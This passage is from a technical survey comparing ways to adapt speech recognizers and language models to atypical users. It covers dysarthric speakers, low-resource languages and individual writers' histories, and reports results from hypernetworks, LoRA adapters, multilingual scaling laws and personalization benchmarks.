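The hypernetwork did better overall than a separate adapter for each dataset, with far fewer trained weights and without information about the speaker's condition. It still left most of the severely dysarthric speech unusable. The training data included only two people with severe dysarthria, so the hypernetwork had little data for learning how to adapt to such speakers.

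The 0.0% for full fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks. Results varied widely, with an interquartile range of 66.7 points. All 33 people with dysarthria also read the same 51 phrases. The researchers kept the speakers separate but not the phrases, so a tuned model could do well partly by recognizing familiar phrases.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues also tuned models to individual test speakers, using 70% of each person's recordings. Across all conditions, the median error was 4.3% for the hypernetwork, 4.4% for personal LoRA adapters, and 2.2% for full personal fine-tuning. For dysarthria, the median was 7.0% for the hypernetwork and 0.0% for both kinds of personal tuning. Here too, repeated phrases probably helped the personal models.

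The hypernetwork worked when its input came from Whisper's encoder, but the researchers could not get good results with a description of the voice from a speaker-verification model. This is probably because Whisper's encoder represents speech by how it sounds and places similar disorders near one another, while a speaker-verification model is designed to tell people apart. More recently, *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) has used a hypernetwork to generate adapters for an audio-language model from its instructions, and similar methods exist for text.

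### Telling the model about the speaker

A written description of a person's speech would be easier to provide than recordings. *When Audio-Language Models Fail to Leverage Multimodal Context for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* tested ten audio-language models on 11,218 recordings with prompts that included a diagnosis or clinicians' ratings of that speech. Before fine-tuning, four models' results changed by less than one percentage point and five models got worse. The tenth, Audio Flamingo 3, appeared to improve greatly only because, without a structured prompt, it often described the audio instead of transcribing it.

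The harm did not depend on whether the description was accurate. On two models, a profile of someone with a different condition did no more harm than the correct one, and unrelated text of the same length did almost as much. Clinical prompts also raised one model's refusal rate from 2.4% to about 24%, mainly because it treated recorded commands to a digital assistant as requests to itself.

After fine-tuning, the descriptions no longer hurt performance, but they helped little. LoRA fine-tuning without clinical information lowered the error rate of Voxtral-Small, the best-performing tuned model, from 13.9% to 6.7%. Training and testing it with clinical profiles gave an error rate of 6.6%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

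The study found that the clinical profile helped more on recordings that the audio-only system transcribed badly. Using the profile only for those recordings would have lowered the overall error rate by about 10%. But the study selected them by the audio-only system's actual errors, which a developer would not know in advance. This selection also favors the system with the profile, because the audio-only system did badly on some of those recordings only by chance. Incorrect profiles worked just as well on Voxtral-Small, so the gain is weak evidence that the model used the clinical details.

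Roll and colleagues found something similar with accents. Telling Phi-4 Multimodal that the speaker was non-native lowered its error rate by 0.1 to 0.3 points, even for native speakers.

A likely explanation is that clinical descriptions are too general. "Imprecise consonants" does not specify which consonants change or what they sound like, and people with the same diagnosis can speak very differently. A transcribed recording shows how one person pronounces particular words. The models may also lack suitable training, although fine-tuning on clinical profiles did not solve the problem. The studies used different models and recordings, and none directly compared descriptions with examples from the same speaker. The finding also suggests that users may lose little by keeping a diagnosis private.

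### Whether this removes the need for personal models

Agarwal and colleagues present their system as a single, universal model that personalizes instantly. It removes the work of training, storing and updating a separate model for each user. Nineteen examples amount to less than two minutes of speech at the average length of the Euphonia test recordings, compared with 18 minutes for the 250 phrases in Tobin and Tomanek's study. Someone whose speech is deteriorating could replace old examples without waiting for a new model, though Agarwal and colleagues did not test this.

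Adapting from examples moves much of the computation from training to use. With nineteen examples of similar length to the new recording, the model receives about twenty times as much audio per request. A server can save the processed examples for reuse, but that takes up memory. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their model needs more computation to run than a small recognizer or a LoRA-based one, but argue that making speech recognition usable for people with moderate to severe dysarthria matters more than speed. This argument is persuasive for speakers with moderate dysarthria, where the error rate is 11.2%, but less so for those with severe dysarthria, where it is 26.7%.

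The examples also need correct transcripts. These are easy to get when the user reads prepared sentences, but harder when the user cannot read or repeat them. Errors in the transcripts could make the model less accurate, and Agarwal and colleagues did not test by how much.

People who can record more would also gain less from each additional example. On the full Euphonia test, the first five examples lowered the error rate by 5.0 points, the next five by 1.1 and the last nine by 0.7. Prompts also have limited room, and Meng and colleagues found that some recognizers stop adapting when the combined audio gets too long. Fine-tuning can use hours of recordings, and the German speaker's error rate was still falling after more than 20 hours.

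Personal models therefore remain most relevant for people with severe disorders. In Tobin and Tomanek's study, fine-tuning with enough recordings lowered the error rate to 15% or less for most speakers with severe disorders. The 26.7% for Gemini is an average on a different test, so it does not show how many of these speakers would reach 15% with examples alone. A developer could start everyone on the shared model with a few examples and offer fine-tuning to those who still get poor transcripts. The two methods could also be combined by adding examples of recent speech to a personal model's prompt, but none of these studies included that combination.

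## One model for many languages or one for each

Speakers of a small language are outlier users whose group is easy to identify, since most people can say which language they speak. A developer can serve them with a group model for their language or a general model that covers many languages. Two opposing effects determine which works better.

Cross-lingual transfer is an improvement in one language that comes from training on others. A model that has learned Spanish needs less text to learn Portuguese, because the two languages have similar words and grammar. But a shared model also has to fit all its languages into a fixed number of weights, which reduces its quality in each one. Researchers call this loss the curse of multilinguality. Choosing between one shared model and a separate model for each language is another case of the trade-off between pooled and individual data.

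The phrase comes from a 2019 paper by Alexis Conneau and colleagues on training a single language model on many languages. In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues studied the effect in 250 languages, using models with about 45 million weights. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues measured it on a larger scale in *ATLAS* (2025), with 774 training runs and models of up to eight billion weights.

### Which languages help each other

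To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained on one language with a bilingual model whose text was half in that language and half in another. If the second language had no effect, the bilingual model would need twice as many tokens to predict the target language equally well, because only half of its tokens are in that language. The transfer score is

score = (2d − b) / d

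where d is the number of tokens the single-language model trained on, here 42 billion, and b is the number the bilingual model needed to match it. A score of 0 means no effect. A bilingual model that needs 2.3 times as many tokens scores −0.3.

The average was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for other pairs. With two billion weights and this much text, the languages in an average pair competed more than they helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages. Close relatives such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally, but over all pairs, how much one language helped another was practically unrelated to how much it gained in return.

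The scores rose with model size and fell with longer training. Transfer should therefore be most valuable in a large model with little text in the target language. Low-resource languages, which have little text or transcribed speech available for training, are usually in this situation. Urdu and Pashto seem to be exceptions, with clearly negative scores for every partner. However, the researchers trained bilingual models only for pairs among ten larger languages. They predicted the other scores from how a multilingual model responded to further training, so the figures for Urdu and Pashto are extrapolations.

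### What it costs to add languages

Longpre and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of 4 to 50 languages and fitted a formula to the results:

L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text in one of its languages. L∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens in the language being tested. The researchers estimated the constants A and B and the four exponents from the training runs. The middle term is the loss from limited capacity, and the last term is the loss from limited data.

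The estimate for φ was 0.11, so adding languages increases the loss from limited capacity. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, so adding languages reduces the loss from limited data, through transfer. Quadrupling the number of languages multiplies the capacity term by 4^0.11, an increase of about 16%, and the data term by 4^−0.04, a decrease of about 5%.

A developer who wants four times as many languages without a higher loss in any of them needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language then needs 32% less text than before (2.74/4 = 0.685). A 5% reduction in the data term reduces the text needed by this much because loss falls slowly as text increases. The figures imply a β of only about 0.15, at which the same reduction would otherwise take 46% more text.

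The saving in computation is much smaller. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the shared model needs 1.4 × 2.74, or 3.84, times as much as the original model. Training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages, would need 4 times as much. The shared model takes up far less storage than four models, but each request requires 1.4 times as much computation. The main reason to share a model is therefore the saving in text, which matters most for languages that have little of it.

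The formula is less reliable for those languages. It assumes that every language supplies the same amount of text and that no text is repeated. In the web dataset that Longpre and colleagues used, English has 2.8 trillion tokens, Hindi 7.9 billion and Swahili 770 million. Swahili, Yoruba and Bambara appear only in the 50-language mixture, and the mixtures with fewer languages consist of languages with much more text. The formula also predicts loss, which is only an indirect guide to how well a model answers questions or translates.

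Languages seem to compete less in post-training, when developers train a language model on examples of particular tasks. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) trained five models of up to eight billion weights on maths problems and on requests that require calling a software tool. They used examples in one to ten languages, adding translations of the same examples for each new language, so no language lost data to another.

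As the number of languages grew, results kept improving in low-resource languages and leveled off in high-resource languages without getting worse. Adding one other language to the English training data improved English results in 75% of comparisons. Some of these gains may come from additional training on the same problems, since each new language also made the training set larger.

### Tuning a shared model or starting from scratch

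A developer who wants a model for one language can train it from scratch or continue training a multilingual model on that language alone. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages, using models with two billion weights. The multilingual model had already trained on a trillion tokens in about 420 languages. It performed better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers do not explain why this number differs between languages.

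The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the multilingual model, which is reasonable if someone else has already published one. The crossover comes later for larger models. The researchers estimate that the computation needed to reach it grows as N^1.65, where N is the number of weights, so the number of tokens grows as about N^0.65. A model with four times as many weights would need about 2.5 times as many tokens.

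Few languages have that much text. In the dataset, English, Russian and French exceed 283 billion tokens, while Chinese, with 125 billion, falls short of even the lower threshold. Reaching that threshold would take 18 passes through the Hindi text or 187 passes through the Swahili text. Repeated text helps less than new text, and the study's single-language models for Hindi and Swahili gained less and less from it. For a low-resource language, it is therefore usually better to tune a multilingual model.

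Kazakh, which has about 22 million speakers, provides a test of the alternative, training a separate model for one language. For *SozKZ*, Tukenov (2026) collected nine billion tokens of Kazakh text and trained four models from scratch, with 50 to 600 million weights. If the N^0.65 rule holds at that size, the crossover for the largest model would begin at roughly 65 billion tokens. The table compares the percentage of questions that model answered correctly with the results for general models whose training data includes some Kazakh.

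| Model | Kazakh culture | Reading comprehension | Topic classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |
| Kazakh only, 600 million weights | 30.3 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 500 million | 31.5 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 32.0 | 26.7 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 34.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |

The Kazakh model did slightly worse than a general model of similar size on questions about Kazakh culture, and scored close to chance on reading comprehension. Its lead in topic classification, which Tukenov emphasizes, is weak evidence of an advantage, because all four Kazakh models scored exactly 25.5% on that test even though the largest has twelve times as many weights as the smallest. Identical scores would be unlikely if the models had learned to recognize topics, but would occur if they all gave the same answer to every text.

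The dedicated tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is a more certain benefit. Tukenov reports that it needs a third to a half as many tokens for Kazakh as the general models' tokenizers, so the same text takes less computation to process.

Specialized models do better when they start from an existing model. Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025), in *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, took a small English model and continued its training separately on each of twelve languages. They tested how often the models preferred a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, and how well they predicted text compared with its English translation. Their models with 180 million weights beat general models with up to 22 times as many on eight of thirteen languages. The exceptions were English, Swedish, Persian, Central Kurdish and Southern Pashto.

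These tests measure how well a model has learned a language, not what it knows or can do in that language. This may partly explain why the small models did so much better here than in the Kazakh study, which included factual questions. Learning grammar seems to require little capacity compared with learning facts.

Glocker and colleagues also trained models on all twelve languages together. These shared models were usually worse than single-language models of the same size on grammar and single sentences, but the larger ones were often better on whole paragraphs for languages with little text. Northern Sámi, which had only 75 million tokens, benefited most consistently from sharing. The twelve languages included its relatives Finnish and Estonian, which have far more text.

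More capacity reduced the competition. The researchers enlarged the 180-million-weight model to 572 million weights by copying each weight matrix four times and halving the values. The larger model initially produces almost the same output as the smaller one, so it keeps what the smaller one learned and has room to learn more. When trained on all twelve languages, the enlarged models were clearly better on paragraphs but hardly better on grammar.

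### A speech recognizer for 1,600 languages

In speech recognition, the largest general model covers far more languages than any of these text experiments. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of recognizers from Meta for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recognizer had covered before. The researchers trained an encoder on 4.3 million hours of speech without transcripts, then trained complete recognizers on transcribed speech. The recognizers range from one with 300 million weights to one that combines an encoder of about seven billion weights with a decoder that works like a language model.

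The table compares both with Whisper large-v3, which has 1.5 billion weights. It gives average character error rates over the languages in each test that Whisper supports.

| Test | Languages | Whisper large-v3 | Smallest Omnilingual model | Largest Omnilingual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS | 81 | 22.6% | 11.8% | 5.6% |
| Common Voice | 76 | 55.6% | 17.6% | 6.4% |
| Multilingual LibriSpeech | 8 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 2.4% |

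The eight languages in the last row are high-resource languages, for which Whisper had a lot of transcribed speech. On these, the smallest Omnilingual model made twice as many errors as Whisper and the largest nearly matched it, as one would expect if many languages had to share limited capacity. On the other two tests, even the smallest model did much better than Whisper, so size cannot explain the difference there. Whisper's high average error rates come largely from languages that it barely supports. On FLEURS, the largest Omnilingual model was better in 65 of the 81 languages. Of the 34 that rank in the world's 50 most spoken, it was better in 24.

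Part of the lead probably comes from familiar recording conditions. Keren and colleagues trained their models on other recordings from all three collections, whereas Whisper was trained on web audio. When they left the FLEURS recordings out of training for a model with a billion weights, its error rate on FLEURS rose from 12.0% to 21.0%.

Transfer did not fully compensate for a lack of data. The largest model's average error rate was 3.1% for languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech, but 18.0% for those with less than 10 hours. It got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 236 of the 249 languages in the first group, but only 195 of the 546 in the second.

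As with disordered speech, developers can give rare data more weight in training. Keren and colleagues sampled each language within a collection in proportion to

(n / N)^β

where n is the number of hours in that language and N the total. With β = 1, every language gets its natural share, and with β = 0, all languages get equal shares. At the value they chose, 0.25, a language with one ten-thousandth as much speech as another is sampled a tenth as often.

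In a test with a billion-weight model, giving languages and collections equal shares instead of their natural ones lowered the error rate from 26.4% to 21.1% for low-resource languages and from 6.8% to 6.3% for high-resource languages. The researchers still chose an intermediate setting because equal shares relied heavily on one large collection of similar recordings and led to more errors on noisier speech.

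### Language adapters and single-language recognizers

A developer can combine a shared model with a small specialized part for each language. Meta's earlier system, Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS), did this for the 102 languages in the full FLEURS test. Its developers trained a billion-weight encoder on all languages together, then added an adapter to every layer and trained a separate set of adapters on each language's recordings.

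Each adapter narrows the layer's output to fewer numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and expands the result again. Because of the middle step, developers cannot merge these adapters into the original weights as they can with LoRA. Choosing the right set of adapters also requires knowing the language.

MMS had an average character error rate of 6.3% on the 102 languages, compared with 6.2% for the largest Omnilingual model. MMS, the older system, was almost as accurate with an encoder about one-seventh the size and roughly 500,000 hours of untranscribed speech, compared with 4.3 million. The adapters are a plausible reason, but MMS also used separate language models to choose between possible transcripts, and the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the adapters' effect.

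Keren and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison. They tuned their simpler models, which lack the language-model decoder, separately on each of eleven languages with 6.5 to 9.9 hours of transcribed speech. These are the character error rates, averaged over the eleven languages:

| Recognizer | 300 million weights | 3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, not tuned to one language | 20.0% | 14.2% |
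| Shared, then tuned to one language | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| Pre-trained encoder tuned directly to one language | 12.6% | 8.6% |

Tuning the shared recognizer removed almost half the errors at the smaller size and just under a third at the larger. A small shared model has the least capacity for each language, so it has the most to gain from specializing. The smaller tuned models also did better than the largest general model, which averaged 11.7% on the same languages.

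The results behind that average vary widely by language. The three-billion-weight models in the last row beat the largest general model on seven of the eleven languages. For Nigerian Fulfulde, the specialized model had an error rate of 14.4%, compared with 26.8% for the general model. For Luxembourgish, the general model was better, with 6.1% compared with 7.1%. A developer would therefore have to test both for each language. The specialized models also benefited from transfer, because they all began with an encoder trained on more than 1,600 languages. Tuning a small one took about an hour on 32 graphics processors, which is cheap for a company but not for most language communities.

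For languages with no training data, Meta released a version that learns from examples in its input, trained in much the same way as the Gemini model for disordered speech. Keren and colleagues tested it on 32 languages removed from the training data. On these languages, the better of two ordinary recognizers had a character error rate of 26.3%, while Meta's version had a rate of 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten.

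The examples help with spelling as well as sounds. In a test where German was one of the removed languages, an ordinary recognizer wrote "vas komt als nekstes" for "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). The model given examples wrote "was komt als nächstes", missing only one letter.

Half of the 32 languages were high-resource ones such as German, so the test may be easier than the real situation. New languages from Meta's own collection, which contains more spontaneous and noisy speech, were much harder. An ordinary recognizer got 47.0% of characters wrong when trained without this collection and 22.6% when trained with it. The collection has about ten hours of transcribed speech per language, recorded by paid local speakers.

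### Specialist and general translation models

Studies of translation seem to disagree about whether specialist models are better. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 systems on 22 language pairs. Google Translate and Tower-Plus-72B, a language model tuned for translation, scored highest on most pairs, but large general models with varied multilingual training came close. Most of the language models did worse on pairs with lower-resource languages, such as English to Tamil and Khmer to English.

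de Gibert and de Gibert (2026), in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto*, found that tuning for translation did not guarantee good results. They measured how closely each system's output matched human translations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | Esperanto to English | English to Esperanto |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB, 3.3 billion weights, built to translate over 200 languages | 67.3 | 59.9 |
| Tower-Plus, 9 billion, tuned for translation and other tasks in 27 languages | 64.6 | 47.0 |
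| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, general | 62.9 | 55.4 |
| Llama 3.1, tuned on Esperanto translation | 61.1 | 52.9 |
| Models trained from scratch for one direction, 61 million each | 61.3 | 55.1 |

The NLLB (No Language Left Behind) family was best in all six translation directions tested, which included Esperanto, Spanish and Catalan. Tower-Plus was worse than Llama at translating into Esperanto, and an older Tower model often failed to write Esperanto at all.

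The two studies are compatible if we distinguish specializing in a task from specializing in a language. The Tower models specialize in translation, but mostly between larger languages, so they are not specialists in Esperanto. De Gibert and de Gibert suspect that the older model's training on ten high-resource languages weakened its other languages. The comparison with Llama cannot confirm this for Tower-Plus, because that model started from Gemma 2.

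Despite their small size, the models trained from scratch beat the tuned version of Llama in four of the six directions. However, they were trained on up to five million sentence pairs per direction, compared with 100,000 for Llama. Training from scratch is more practical here than it was for a general Kazakh model because translation is a narrow task with a lot of Esperanto data.

Qian and Scherrer tried to explain the weak results in low-resource languages by measuring how much of each model's token vocabulary each language uses. For example, 3,000 Arabic sentences used 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in one model's vocabulary, or 1.6%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had especially low shares in nearly all models, and languages with lower shares tended to have worse translations in nearly all of them. A low share may only mean that the model was trained on little text in the language, so expanding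 the vocabulary would not necessarily improve the translations.

### Recent general models on small languages

Speakers of small languages may still need specialized models, because leading general models from 2025 did not translate every language well in tests. *Nsanku* (Moore, Owusu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general models on translation between English and 43 Ghanaian languages. Each score is the average of two measures of overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score at 26.9, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 24.9 and GPT-4.1 at 23.2. No model combined high scores with consistent results across languages.

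All the test sentences were Bible verses, so the scores may not apply to everyday language. Siwu, one of the smaller languages, had the highest average, ahead of widely spoken ones such as Twi and Ewe. One possible reason is that the models had seen some of these Bible translations in training. The study did not test a specialist system such as NLLB, so it does not show whether one would have done better.

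Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, had models translate English passages into other languages and back, and used a language model to score how much of the meaning survived. The method requires no human translation, so it is practical for languages with few resources. Leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on sequences of high-resource languages and below 50 on sequences of low-resource languages. Translations that score below 80 generally need human review.

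These figures do not cover the leading models of late 2026, which may do considerably better, and the usual multilingual benchmarks are a poor way to find out. Skorobogat and colleagues compared six model variants. Scores on a translated maths test correlated strongly with scores on a similar test in English (0.94), but hardly at all with users' ratings of the models in other languages (−0.09). Most errors on the translated test were reasoning mistakes, and the models usually reasoned in English whatever the language of the question.

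Round-trip scores correlated at 0.94 with the same user ratings, but those ratings covered only Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish. For a language such as Siwu, a developer would still need speakers to check that a high round-trip score means the translations are good.

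## Adapting a language model to one user's history

A way of writing or judging things may belong to one person, unlike a small language, which a group shares. Many people leave a record of such habits in their messages, reviews and articles. A developer can use this record to personalize a language model by putting parts of the record in the prompt or by training the model on it.

### How the main methods work

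Suppose Ines writes for a moss society's newsletter. The headlines of her 200 articles all start with a species' Latin name and contain no verbs. She now wants a headline for an article about a moss that grows on station roofs.

With retrieval, a search program finds a few old articles that resemble the new one and puts them into the prompt with their headlines. A common ranking rule, BM25, scores each article by the words it shares with the new text. Retrieval requires no training and can use an article that Ines finished an hour ago. However, the prompt includes only the old articles that the search found, and four headlines without verbs may not be enough to stop the model from using a verb in the new headline.

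A written profile takes up less of the prompt. A language model summarizes the history once, perhaps as "writes about mosses, uses Latin names, likes short headlines", and the developer adds it to every request. This summary leaves out the rule about verbs.

A profile can also consist of numbers, as in the method that Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Retrieval*. A language model converts each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts eight extra vectors for Ines until, placed in front of her articles, they make her actual headlines more likely. Eight more vectors depend on the request. A small network scores how relevant each old article is to the new one, and older articles lose part of their score:

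adjusted score = s − a·log(1 + Δt) − b·log(1 + Δk)

Here s is the relevance score, Δt is the time since the old article, and Δk is the number of articles since then. Training determines the values of a and b. The method averages the old articles' vectors, weighting each by its score, then converts the average into eight vectors and adds these to Ines's own eight. In a test on film tagging, removing both age penalties lowered accuracy from 75.1% to 71.4%.

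The standard method for training a LoRA adapter for each user is One PEFT Per User, which Zhaoxuan Tan and colleagues introduced in 2024. The developer first trains an adapter on many people's articles and headlines to teach the model to write headlines, then merges it into the model. Next, the developer trains a second adapter on Ines's articles alone, with each article as the input and its headline as the desired output. This training uses all 200 headlines, which provide more evidence of the rule about verbs than a prompt with four examples.

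A hypernetwork produces such an adapter without training on Ines's data. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes one designed for phones. It works much like the hypernetwork for atypical speech, but its input is eight of Ines's articles with their headlines, and the phone reuses the resulting adapter for all later requests. Small networks reduce the vector representing Ines to 16 numbers, which determine how to combine 16 patterns learned from other users into the adapter's matrices.

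Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?*, do without a complete adapter for each user. Their method, LINEUP, trains 32 small adapters, called factors, on many users together. Ines's history selects some of these factors, and her new article determines how to weight four of them:

D = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃ + w₄F₄

D is the change to one of the model's weight matrices, and each F is one factor's contribution. A further correction handles some of what the factors miss. It is controlled by eight numbers, which are all that the method trains for Ines.

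### What the tests measure

Most studies of these methods use LaMP, a benchmark that Alireza Salemi and colleagues presented in 2024. In four of its tasks, a model predicts which of two papers a researcher cited, which of 15 tags a person gave a film, which of 15 categories a news article belongs to, or how many stars a reviewer gave a product. In others, it writes a news headline, the title of a scholarly paper or a paraphrase of a tweet. Each request comes with the user's earlier records.

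Written text is usually scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user wrote. Users are not asked which output they would prefer. Suppose Ines's own headline was "Tortula muralis above platform nine". The output "Tortula muralis thrives above platform nine" breaks her rule against verbs but scores 0.91 out of 1, while "Tortula muralis: a roof without soil" follows the rule and scores 0.36.

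Two measures can rank the same personalization methods in opposite order. Augenstein and colleagues compared personalized methods with one adapter shared by all users. On Reddit posts, with one of their small models, putting a user's examples in the prompt made their real posts easier to predict for 99% of users but raised ROUGE-1 for only 3%. The hypernetwork made the posts easier to predict for 19% of users and raised ROUGE-1 for 79%.

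A higher score may also mean that the model has learned the task rather than the user. In *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) measured these effects separately. On film tagging, an untuned model got 13.6% right without retrieval and 27.8% with it. An adapter trained on other people's film tags got 46.8% without any information about the user and 54.7% with retrieval. Comparing a personally tuned model with an untuned one that uses retrieval would therefore credit personal tuning with gains that came from other people's data.

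### Retrieval compared with personal tuning

Two studies, one by Sui and colleagues and one by Cao and colleagues, compared retrieval with the kind of personal adapter that Tan and colleagues introduced. Sui and colleagues used the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 and retrieved the best-matching record. Cao and colleagues used the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and tried retrieving one, two and four records, and the table shows their best result. Product ratings are scored by the average error in stars, so lower is better.

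| Task | Retrieval (Sui and colleagues) | Personal adapter (Sui and colleagues) | Retrieval (Cao and colleagues) | Personal adapter (Cao and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags | 55.2% | 61.9% | 59.8% | 67.9% |
| Product ratings | 0.216 | 0.181 | 0.375 | 0.218 |
| News categories | 81.7% | 80.1% | 80.3% | 79.4% |
| News headlines | 0.198 | 0.216 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| Scholarly titles | 0.504 | 0.535 | 0.516 | 0.502 |

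Personal tuning outperformed retrieval on film tags and product ratings in both studies, while retrieval did slightly better on news categories. This is probably because tags and ratings depend on habits that show in all of a person's records, such as how freely they give five stars. For news, one similar article from the person's history may be enough to identify the category. The studies' results conflict on scholarly titles, but that test has only 107 requests from 101 people.

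Combining the two methods does not always help. When Cao and colleagues added a retrieved record to the prompt of the personal adapters, accuracy rose from 79.4% to 80.9% on news categories but fell from 67.9% to 54.2% on film tags.

Geyko and colleagues tested how much a personal adapter helps when the prompt already contains one retrieved record. They used a three-billion-parameter model and the users with the longest histories. Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 48.8% on film tags, but by only 0.6 points on news categories, and the headline score rose by 0.001. The average rating error fell from 0.223 to 0.205 stars, while results on titles and tweets got slightly worse.

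The newer methods did best in their developers' own tests. LINEUP beat both retrieval and personal adapters on all six of its tasks, scoring 64.5% on film tags. The learned vectors of Cao and colleagues came first on all six of their tasks, scoring 75.1% on film tags, but with a smaller model, retrieval did better on scholarly titles.

The learned vectors had an advantage over the separate personal adapters because the method trained its shared parts on all the test users' histories together. When Cao and colleagues trained these parts on half of the users and tested them on the other half without personal vectors, accuracy on film tags was 62.7%, compared with 60.7% for the model without personalization. Users who join after training may therefore benefit much less until they have their own vectors.

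### How much history a user needs

The effect of a longer history depends on the task. Sui and colleagues limited each person's history to their earliest records and kept the test requests the same. The table shows accuracy on news categories, where a full history averages 220 articles.

| Records available | No personalization | Retrieval | Personal adapter | LINEUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 75.0% | 79.3% | 80.6% |
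| 8 | 78.3% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 80.7% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 78.8% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
| All | 78.3% | 81.7% | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Retrieval was worse than no personalization when there were few records, probably because the best match was often poor. It overtook the personal adapter somewhere above 32 records, as the chance of finding a close match grew.

Personal tuning improved film tagging more for people with longer histories. Geyko and colleagues found that a personal adapter raised accuracy by an average of 0 to 4 points for people with fewer than 100 records, and by 17 points for the eight people with 100 or more. These eight account for much of the reported 12.7-point gain over all requests. When every person counted equally, the average gain was 3.0 points. The median history had 36 records, so a typical user in this test gained little.

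The researchers also trained each adapter on another person's history. These adapters gained 1.2 points averaged over all requests and 1.0 point with each person weighted equally. Most of the improvement on film tags therefore depended on using the person's own history, although for the average person about a third of it did not.

In an experiment on headline generation by Sui and colleagues, a personal adapter trained on a single record raised the ROUGE-1 score from 0.186 to 0.215. Training on the user's full history, which averaged 270 records, raised the score only slightly further, to 0.216. One headline can show very little of a person's style, so most of the gain probably came from extra training on the task, which another person's headline might have provided just as well.

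Augenstein and colleagues focused on short histories, with eight examples from each person. They trained the hypernetwork on one set of people and tested it on others. These are the ROUGE-1 scores, from 0 to 100, for a model with one billion weights. The brackets show the share of people whose score was higher than with the shared adapter.

| Method | Product reviews | Reddit posts | Scholarly titles |
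|---|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 33.4 | 26.9 | 41.9 |
| Examples in the prompt | 33.8 (61%) | 26.7 (41%) | 41.7 (48%) |
| Personal adapter | 33.5 (56%) | 26.9 (50%) | 41.9 (49%) |
| Hypernetwork | 34.8 (87%) | 28.2 (83%) | 42.3 (53%) |

The hypernetwork did best on all three tasks, but it beat the shared adapter by less than 1.5 points. The personal adapters had only two training steps on the eight examples. The result suggests that a hypernetwork is the better choice for someone with a short history, but it doesn't suggest that a hypernetwork would beat personal tuning on hundreds of records.

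### Users whom nobody resembles

Most of these methods rely on what a model has learned from other people, so they should help least when nobody resembles the user. Hypernetworks and LINEUP rely on it most. If no mixture of the learned patterns produces headlines without verbs, estimating the mixture better will not help Ines. Sui and colleagues derive an error bound for LINEUP's personal correction that includes a separate term for this limit, which measures the gap between the best correction the shared patterns allow and the best possible one.

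One analysis estimated how much different users' personal adapters have in common. For each adapted matrix, the 32 directions that best described one set of users' adapters accounted for 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters, measured by squared size, compared with 0.8% for 32 random directions. Directions from adapters trained on randomly mixed users covered only 14 to 21 percentage points less than those from real users, so much of what the adapters share probably reflects the task rather than types of people. These averages do not show how much of an unusual user's adapter the shared directions would miss.

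Augenstein and colleagues expect a hypernetwork, or examples in the prompt, to serve an "iconoclastic" user badly, and think that only fine-tuning would help such a person much, but they did not test this. In their experiment, the hypernetwork brought no improvement for 13% of people on product reviews, 17% on Reddit posts and 47% on scholarly titles. These people may have been unusual, or their scores may have varied by chance.

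In a related test, when the hypernetwork received another person's examples, its average score on product reviews fell from 34.8 to 33.1, slightly below the shared adapter's 33.4. If it gave an unusual user an adapter suited to a more common type of user, that adapter could likewise perform worse than the shared one.

Both LaMP comparisons included Profile-to-PEFT, a hypernetwork that generates an adapter from a written profile and, in one comparison, also from retrieved records. On film tags, where personal tuning helps most, it was less accurate than personal adapters, by 9.8 points in one study and 3.4 in the other. On news categories, it was slightly more accurate in both. This is indirect evidence that film tagging is harder than news categorization to predict from other people's habits, but the written profiles may omit the details relevant to tagging.

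None of these studies reports its results by how far each user is from the average. The breakdown by history length is not a substitute, because the number of reviews a user has written does not show how unusual those reviews are. The choice of test users also limits what the averages can show, since the LaMP comparisons by Sui et al. and Cao et al. test about 50 to 100 of the most active users per task, who have far more data than most.

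Researchers could fill this gap with data they already have. They could group people by how badly a shared model predicts their texts, then compare the methods within each group on a second model, much as Nguyen and colleagues did for speakers with impaired speech.

### Training on what a person has read

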